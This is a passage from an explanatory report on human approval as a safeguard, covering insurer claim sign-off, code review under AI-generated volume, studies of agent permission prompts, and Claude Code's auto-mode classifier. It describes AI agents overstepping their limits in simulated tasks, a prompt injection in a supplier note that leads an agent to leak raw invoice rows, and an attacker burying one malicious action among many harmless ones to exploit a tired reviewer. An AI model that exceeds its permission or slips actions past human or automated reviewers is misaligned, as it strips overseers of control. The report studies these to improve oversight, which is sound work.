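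If the former employees are right, PxDx closely fits Green's account, although he wrote about governments and Cigna is a company. Cigna could say that doctors reviewed its denials because doctors signed them, but Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. The Home Office also cites human review when answering criticism of IPIC, but it has offered much less evidence of how well that review works.

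The best reply to Green is that a named person is worth having even if they are a poor safety check. A signature identifies someone who took responsibility, and it gives the patient a decision to appeal and a court something to examine. The California lawsuit supports this, because the main surviving claim depends on Cigna's alleged promise that a medical director would decide. If Cigna had promised only that software would apply its coverage policy, signing denials in bulk would have broken no such promise.

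But that benefit comes from being able to hold the company to its word, which a signature alone doesn't make possible. Van Terheyden had a signed letter from the start, and a second Cigna doctor signed another when he appealed. He won because an independent reviewer read his record and had the power to overrule Cigna. An insurer could offer the same appeal and take legal responsibility for its decisions while admitting that software made the first one. Naming a person can also direct blame at someone with little control over the system. After Charlene Murphey's death, a jury convicted the nurse and the hospital went unpunished.

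Green's objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating sign-off as a safeguard than against requiring it. A requirement for human review is useful if outsiders can find out whether the review takes place and someone is penalized when it doesn't. His own remedy could fail in much the same way, since an agency can write a justification as mechanically as a doctor can sign a denial.

### How to tell whether a review is real

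Time per case is the easiest thing to measure. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so an average like Cigna's, if accurate, is strong evidence that doctors didn't read most of the files. But a doctor who studies one claim in every hundred for two minutes and signs the rest unread also averages 1.2 seconds. Such a spot check might catch a faulty rule but would do little for the other 99 patients. Longer times prove less, because a reviewer may leave a case open while doing something else, or wait out a minimum time set by managers.

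Reversal rates vary greatly depending on whether they count all refusals or only those appealed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a congressional committee had looked at Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Roughly 16% of all refusals were therefore reversed, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be applied to all refusals.

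Appeals over other denials may be much rarer. For PxDx, where the bills were typically a few hundred dollars, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Rogin, a journalist at PBS News Hour, cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. If 80% of those appeals had succeeded, the insurers could still have reported that more than 99.8% of their denials stood. A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless, because patients often send new information with an appeal.

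The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is as ambiguous as the approval rate for permission prompts. If a manager sets a target for rejections, reviewers can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

Planted test cases avoid some of these problems because the organisers know the right answer, as with the dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw. An insurer could mix invented claims that deserve payment into the batches marked for denial and count how many the doctors approve. It should also include invented claims that deserve denial, to measure how often the doctors overturn correct denials. The results can mislead if the planted cases are too obvious or if reviewers learn to recognise them. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted cases scores 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. Test cases for immigration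 decisions may be hard to write because experienced officials can disagree about the right answer.

Written authority to reject a recommendation is the weakest evidence that officials are free to use it. The Home Office encourages staff in a user guide to reject bad recommendations, but the guide can't show what happens to an official who does so often. Better evidence would be whether managers reverse rejections and whether officials who reject many recommendations fall behind on other work. Few rejections might mean that officials are afraid to use their authority, or that they seldom need it.

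Simple arithmetic can show whether reviewers have enough time to refuse sign-off. One of Cigna's medical directors denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Spending five minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, the full working time of about 31 doctors, while spending ten seconds on each would take about 167 hours, roughly one doctor's working month. The time needed depends on what counts as a review. Comparing a code with a policy might take ten seconds, but deciding whether a patient needed a blood test would require opening the file.

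## Review of code changes in software companies

Software companies rarely let a developer change a live product alone. After finishing a piece of work, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Colleagues read a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, leave comments, and approve the change or ask for corrections. If the company requires approval, the developer can't merge the change (add it to the shared code) until someone approves it.

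Some companies add a second approval step, in which a change approval board from outside the team decides which changes may go live. Both steps are forms of default-deny. They also help companies meet a common regulatory requirement, segregation of duties, under which someone other than the author must approve a change.

A pull request gives a reviewer more information than a prompt to approve one shell command, because it shows a whole piece of work. If the reviewer misses a fault, the company can often undo the change with another change, called a revert.

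### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence on approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme that Google acquired. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 software professionals estimated how often their organisation released changes to the main application they worked on, how long a finished change took to reach users, and how long it took to restore service after a failure. They also estimated the change failure rate, the percentage of changes that degraded the service and needed a fix.

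DORA then looked for links between these answers and how organisations approved changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by boards or senior managers was associated with slower delivery, and that there was no evidence that it was associated with fewer failures. The programme's founders had reported similar findings a year earlier in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. The book, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports that organisations with external approval released changes less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their failure rates were no different.

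DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release their work in large batches. A batch of forty changes is more likely to contain a fault than a single change, and the faulty line is harder to find. Approvers far removed from the work may also not understand what they are approving.

Boards plausibly slow delivery, since a change finished at a random moment waits an average of three and a half days for a board that meets once a week. The finding on failures is much weaker evidence of cause, because companies may set up boards after bad outages. Suppose a board cuts a company's failure rate from 30% to 20%. In a later survey, that company would still have a higher failure rate than one with no board and a 10% rate. DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to instability by adding approvals.

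Old, tightly connected systems could also be the reason some companies have both approval boards and more failures. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and it suspects that both heavy processes and tightly connected systems contribute. The failure rates are also respondents' own estimates, which may be biased if they resent the board. A correlation can't establish *Accelerate*'s claim that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Still, a safeguard that adds days to each change should have a visible benefit, and two rounds of this research found none.

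DORA favours having a colleague review the work while it is in progress, running automated tests, and giving extra scrutiny to changes that look risky. It doesn't recommend removing the approval step. Its advice depends on colleagues having time to review.

### What happens as the queue fills

The simplest queueing model shows how quickly time can run out. It assumes that changes arrive at random, that reviews vary randomly in length, and that reviewers take changes in order. If reviewers can clear 10 changes a day, then

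average time to clear a change = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day) days.

| Arrivals per day | Average time to clear | Changes waiting or under review | Reviewers' spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 | 10% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 | 5% |
| 10 or more | No stable limit | Keeps growing | None |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arriving changes a day adds 19% to the work and quadruples the wait, because reviewers have less spare time to recover from a bad day. With 8 arrivals they can work off a backlog at two changes a day, but with 9.5 they clear only one extra change every two days, and another bad day usually comes before they catch up. At 12 arrivals the backlog grows by two changes a day for as long as the rate lasts.

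Review capacity is the number of reviewers multiplied by the number of changes each can clear in a day. A manager with a growing queue can therefore slow the flow of new work, add reviewers, or accept less time on each review. If the manager does nothing, reviews will probably become less thorough, because any reviewer can start reading less carefully without anyone approving it or noticing. Slowing new work or adding reviewers requires a decision and has visible consequences, such as a missed target or developers taken off other work.

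Tony Garcia, information-security chief at the financial technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that his company's agents can produce dozens of pull requests in a day, until a person "just rubber-stamps a bunch of PRs to get them done". This is one manager's account, but he has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own controls.

A program can comment on any number of code changes, but it adds reviewing capacity only if it catches what people would have caught. Otherwise, the changes get a shallower review. Automated review also creates some work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling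 more changes, although this may be because the most overloaded teams are the ones that adopt it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month.

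The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

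The queue model suggests why the company could not keep both its old waiting time and its old time per review. An imaginary team that could clear 10 changes a day and received 5 would have half its time free. With the same growth as this company, it would receive 15.5 a day and be able to clear 15, so it could no longer keep up. To get back to its old waiting time, it would have to spend about 27% less time on each review.

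The total amount of careful review rose, even though people commented on a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the target, people commented on about 39. By the end, there were 310 for each original 100, and people commented on about 65 of them, but the number that no person reviewed had risen from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fixed amount of attention and approved the remaining changes without commenting.

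A silent approval isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong, or an AI program may already have pointed out the problems. Reviewers also don't seem to have approved AI's work more readily than other work. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The share of all pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. Pure rubber-stamping would push that share up, though some developers may have abandoned their own changes.

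Code quality did not visibly collapse either. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (the store of code for one project).

These results support the worry that people examine changes less as volume grows, but they weaken the claim that harm soon follows. Slower harm is still possible, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were looking. A change can also make code harder to maintain for years without ever causing a revert. More worryingly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They also sorted changes largely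 by title, and AI tools write titles more uniformly than people do.

At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit (saved piece of work) to completion. This figure later improved, but for changes on which a person commented, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review, which may have been reasonable for routine changes. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for the depth of review as well as for output.

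### Who reviews AI's changes in open-source projects?

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, so researchers can study many at once. *On Autopilot?* (Gao et al., 2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person together with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. Among contributors who owned relatively little of a project's code, whose work would normally seem to need the most checking, merged changes averaged 0.03 reviews and took 0.62 days when they had worked with AI, compared with 4.76 reviews and 1.82 days when they had worked alone.

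Rubber-stamping could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between the two groups of changes. People may use AI more for small, safe edits, or in projects where few changes get reviewed. The AI-assisted group of low-ownership contributors also included only 692 merged changes, compared with 5,385 without AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a reason to suspect such differences. It covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which kept people with many pull requests from dominating the results. This suggests that the gap comes mostly from a small number of prolific people whose work is seldom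 reviewed. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Review rates can also overstate human oversight when they include reviews by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), by Duma and colleagues, found that 71% of agent-written pull requests received a review, slightly more than human-written ones in the same repositories. In 58% of those cases, every reviewer was an AI agent, so a person left a recorded review on only about 30% of agent-written pull requests.

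People may work harder on AI-generated code when they do discuss it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong, Noei and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with Gao's result, because the analysis leaves out changes that nobody discussed. Reviewers may be reading some AI changes closely and letting many others pass unread, which is sensible only if they choose the right changes to read.

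### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times then reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell had announced a new rule in a briefing note. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

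Amazon denies this. It told Fortune that such engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public statement, Amazon said it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

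An early version of an internal document for the meeting casts some doubt on the denial. According to the Financial Times, it named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as announcing "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the most important retail systems. These practices were part of a 90-day reset, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. The reset required two people to review each code change, according to *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

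Both sides could be telling the truth about the reset, because a rule that covers every change to certain systems is not a requirement "for engineers working with AI tools", even if problems with AI helped prompt it. That doesn't explain the sentence about junior engineers, which may have described a proposal that Amazon dropped or never enforced. It would be wrong to cite Amazon as a company known to require senior sign-off on AI-assisted code.

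No public figures show whether the reset reduced outages. Fewer outages in the following months would be weak evidence that it did, because a company that acts after its worst week can expect better weeks anyway.

Under the reported sign-off rule, if a senior engineer who can clear 10 reviews a day already gets 8, another 1.5 from junior colleagues would raise the average wait from half a day to two days. Engineers could avoid the wait by not mentioning that they had used AI. At a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where about 90% of pull requests were AI-authored by the end of the study, the rule would cover nearly everything junior engineers wrote. Choosing the 335 systems where a mistake would hurt customers most is a better way to ration reviewers' time, since nobody has to establish how an engineer wrote the code.

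## Three studies of better approval prompts

Three papers from 2026 look for ways to make better use of the attention people give to AI agents' permission prompts. One proposes sending fewer prompts, another lets users set rules before the agent starts, and the third adds information to each prompt. The first supports its proposal with a simulation, while the other two report experiments with people.

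### Asking less often

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. A program scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. Turan counts letting one of the most dangerous actions run as 50 times worse than a needless prompt. With those weights and no allowance for fatigue, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer.

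To add fatigue, the model gives the reviewer a reliability *r*, which is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on the load, meaning the number of actions reviewed so far, and on the capacity *C*, the number a person can review before starting to tire:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at the 50th. It reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th and stays there. The last column of the table gives the chance of stopping a dangerous action that is equally likely to come anywhere in the queue.

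| Actions referred | Reliability at the last review | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 87% |
| 65 | 20% | 75% |
| 80 | 20% | 65% |
| 125 | 20% | 48% |

Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the program referred all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it referred 80 of them (64%), 42% got through, including those the program allowed without asking. A reviewer with twice the capacity also did better with fewer prompts. Referring every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while the safest setting, which referred 72% of actions, let 22% through.

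Referring fewer actions helps only if the risk score removes mostly safe ones, which moves the dangerous ones nearer the front of the queue. Even the most tired reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five, so if the program chose actions at random, referring more of them would always stop more dangerous ones. Dropping 45 of the 125 actions at random would cut the share of dangerous actions stopped from about 48% to 41%. A company with a poor filter would gain nothing from cutting prompts this way.

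An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the program refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews before the malicious one. At the 45th review, the reviewer's reliability is 60%, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the program refers only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

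Turan assumed the fatigue formula in this model and didn't fit it to any real reviewer's decisions, so none of these figures is evidence about people. The list of actions is also unusual, because 83 of the 125 are labeled dangerous, and one person chose those labels. When Turan had a language model label the same list in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

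The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who also simulated one in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They based their curves on psychology research, and their reviewer's accuracy rises during a warm-up period before it declines. In the three examples they plot, accuracy eventually falls to between 50% and 70%, a much milder decline than Turan's drop to 20%. Cutting prompts has less benefit when the decline is milder.

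Real approvers may also refuse far fewer dangerous commands from the start. Even early in a session, Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands planted for them, so protection might still be poor with fewer prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that outside the laboratory, 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code approved more and commented less as they gained experience, though the code may have improved.

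Reviewers sometimes improve over time, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did six programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes left a hidden defect in code that passed the basic checks. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Everyone saw those results, so the gain could have come from practice instead of feedback, and six tasks may be too few to tire anyone. But telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort, and they often don't realize they missed anything. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

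Asking users for confirmation more often can save time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when an agent should stop for confirmation by weighing the time a check takes against the time lost redoing work after an unnoticed mistake. When 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes, tasks took 13.5% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra checks. The method assumes that users can redo the work, so it would need changing for irreversible actions.

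Software could also ask less often by predicting the answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an agent could share in various situations. A system that learned from their answers predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, so about one prediction in seven was wrong. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions. In daily use, the system could also treat careless approvals as preferences, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

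### Setting rules in advance

Users could instead state their preferences directly, before they are tired or in a hurry. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day that included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. Eleven of the actions were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip and reading the user's private messages.

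Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others decided on only ten actions, and a language model let the other eight run. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, ran automatically for this group.

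| | Approving each action | Model review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules got fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but they were less protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

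The 53.9% for model review also reflects users' decisions. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, and users then approved nearly half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including booking the ride to the airport.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were so broad. Spending money covered both the airport ride, which the user needed, and the lounge pass, which nobody had requested. "Allow" would have let the agent buy the pass, and "never" would have left the user without a ride. Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, where every action turned out to be overreach. There, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked nothing they needed. They couldn't have known that in advance, and may have wanted to be able to approve some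 actions.

It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. Even counting everything that "never" rules blocked, 60% of all overreach in this group ran, compared with 40% among people who approved each action. So it doesn't seem to be just that the people most opposed to overreach had chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. The model-review group had about as many prompts and approved far less, so having fewer prompts doesn't explain it either. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the agent was already under control, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

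Some of these approvals probably weren't mistakes. The agent's call to the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but 88% of people who decided on every action allowed it, and many users would welcome the help. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action approved about 32% of overreach prompts, while those who had written rules approved 61%, so the gap remains. Some people also seem to have gone against their own earlier wishes. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them about similar situations. When rule-writers had answered "never" but later got a prompt, they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases.

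The groups weren't entirely random, because Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules. In the original random sample, the rule-writers still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. That analysis included only 16 rule-writers, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The rule-writers' difference from model review was less certain even in the full sample, and it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

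The simulated day is a bigger limitation. The lounge pass cost participants nothing, and nobody read their real messages. With their own money and secrets at stake, they might have refused more often. They might also have thought harder about the rules or changed them after seeing the consequences, which an 11-minute session gave them little chance to do.

The 16 standing "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without a prompt, so the results don't show that all standing rules are weak. Those rules also blocked 11 necessary actions, and narrower rules might block fewer. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the software could offer a rule for that person alone and keep asking about new recipients. Before users choose "ask", it could also show them which actions would trigger prompts. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users who refuse an action specify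 whether they are rejecting only that action or the entire approach.

Rules in plain language also need software that can tell which actions they cover. In the experiment, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 tools using the developers' descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule for each type of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence only reduced the 14% to 11%, because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

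### How a permitted step can complete a forbidden task

A user can write a sensible rule, read every prompt and still approve something they have forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note. The agent reads the note, follows the instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

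That request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. The user can recognise the problem only by connecting the attachment to the original instruction and to a step the agent took earlier. A narrow rule allowing messages to the auditor would be worse, because the agent would then send the file without asking for approval.

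A full log of the agent's actions contains the missing information, but the user has to find the two or three lines that matter. Hossain and colleagues built a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger to find those lines for the user. Its software records what each tool call did, without relying on the agent's description. It also tracks where files come from. If the agent makes a new file after reading three others, the software treats the new file as derived from all three.

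Before a consequential action, the display shows the user's original restriction word for word, next to the exact file and recipient. It also shows a short statement of how they are connected. In the invoice example, the statement is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file to the auditor. The user can open the records behind the statement. The display doesn't label the action a violation, so the user decides whether it is one.

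Knowing a file's sources isn't always enough. A correct summary of the totals comes from the raw rows, just as a copy of them does, so the software has to record whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. Treating every input as a source makes the software less likely to miss sensitive data, but could also make a harmless file look suspicious.

### What people did with more information

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval displays on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions, for 960 in total. The plain prompt briefly described the action. A more detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings. The log display also showed the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence.

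| | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions right | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the plain prompt and the ledger. Nearly three-quarters of that drop came from the added information. Organising the same facts better accounted for the remaining 8 percentage points, from 32.5% to 24.2%. That gain is uncertain because, after adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the plausible range ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

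There is better evidence that the ledger saves time. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log and seemed to understand the situation at least as well, so it is a sensible choice over a log even if it prevents no additional harm. Google's redesign of Chrome's SSL warning, by contrast, made people more cautious without improving their understanding much.

The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the kind of case that seems to need it most. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions with the ledger and the same number with the log. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how a file passed through several others. A small diagram of the chain might work better.

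A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its users so that it set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new version, the 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the ledger experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy better than with the log, but Hossain and colleagues never showed them a wrong or incomplete statement.

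Some statements would be wrong in real use. In a separate test of 120 unsafe actions, the ledger's software flagged 107, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. A person relying on the statements might well approve the seven missed actions, and more confidently than if they had seen only a plain prompt.

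Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But automatic blocking depends on complete records. When some were missing and the software blocked every action it couldn't evaluate, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. In those cases it would be better to ask a person and explain what evidence is missing.

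### What each change costs

The three changes affect users' time differently, and only two of the studies measured how much legitimate work people refused.

| Change | Danger or overreach let through | Time or prompts | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring 64% of actions instead of all (simulated) | 42% instead of 57% | 80 reviews instead of 125 | Not modelled |
| Users' own rules instead of approving each action | about 60% instead of 40% | 129 seconds instead of 142 | "Never" rules blocked 3% of necessary actions |
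| Ledger instead of plain prompt | 24% instead of 55% | 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 | 14% refused instead of 8% |

Referring fewer actions for approval seems to take the least time, because people have fewer requests to review. It probably also reduces mistaken refusals, since people who see fewer legitimate requests have fewer chances to refuse one. The model leaves out this benefit because its simulated reviewer never refuses a safe action. The time saved by writing rules was too small to distinguish from chance, but it might grow with use, since people write the rules once and an agent may work for them for months.

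Whether the ledger is worth using depends heavily on how rare unsafe actions are. Half the actions in the experiment were unsafe. If only 10 of 1,000 were unsafe and people kept the same habits, they would stop about three more unsafe actions with the ledger than with the plain prompt, but would refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for routine file edits. People would probably refuse fewer legitimate actions if unsafe ones were that rare, but they might also stop reading the ledger carefully.

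Showing people fewer prompts could leave time for better ones. People took about twice as long with the ledger as with a plain prompt, so a team that used a filter to halve its prompts could use the ledger for the rest without spending more time overall. In the experiment, people stopped 45% of unsafe actions with the plain prompt and 75.8% with the ledger. If those rates held, the combination would stop more unsafe actions than plain prompts for every action, as long as the filter referred at least 60% of the unsafe actions to people. Choosing half of all actions at random would refer 50% of the unsafe ones, so the filter would only have to do somewhat better than chance.

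## Replacing the human approver with a classifier: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode leaves most approval decisions to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may run. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did, but those commands were clearly dangerous. It has done much worse in tests with vague requests or commands that look harmless.

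### Which actions the classifier checks

Claude Code first applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules. But auto mode suspends allow rules that let the agent run almost any code, such as one that allows every Python program, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.

Claude Code then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, since developers can review and undo those edits with version control. Some files in the folder, including Claude Code's own settings, have extra protection. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

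The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer without reasoning, and it is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding, so only flagged actions wait for the slower check.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including force-pushing (overwriting the history of shared code), deleting cloud storage in bulk and turning off logging. Other rules treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been someone else's.

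According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code denies an action if a check produces no verdict, for instance because it times out. Auto mode is therefore default-deny for actions that reach the classifier and default-allow for ordinary project edits.

### Why the agent's explanations are left out

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the output of tools, because attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

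Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made it worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, it can't determine, for example, whether an agent that cancels job abc123 looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that Claude Code collects itself. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and checks whether the destination is public before a push. Hossain and colleagues took a similar approach with their ledger.

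The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation. If a user says "don't push", it blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. But it rereads the conversation for these limits each time, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

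### What agents do after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

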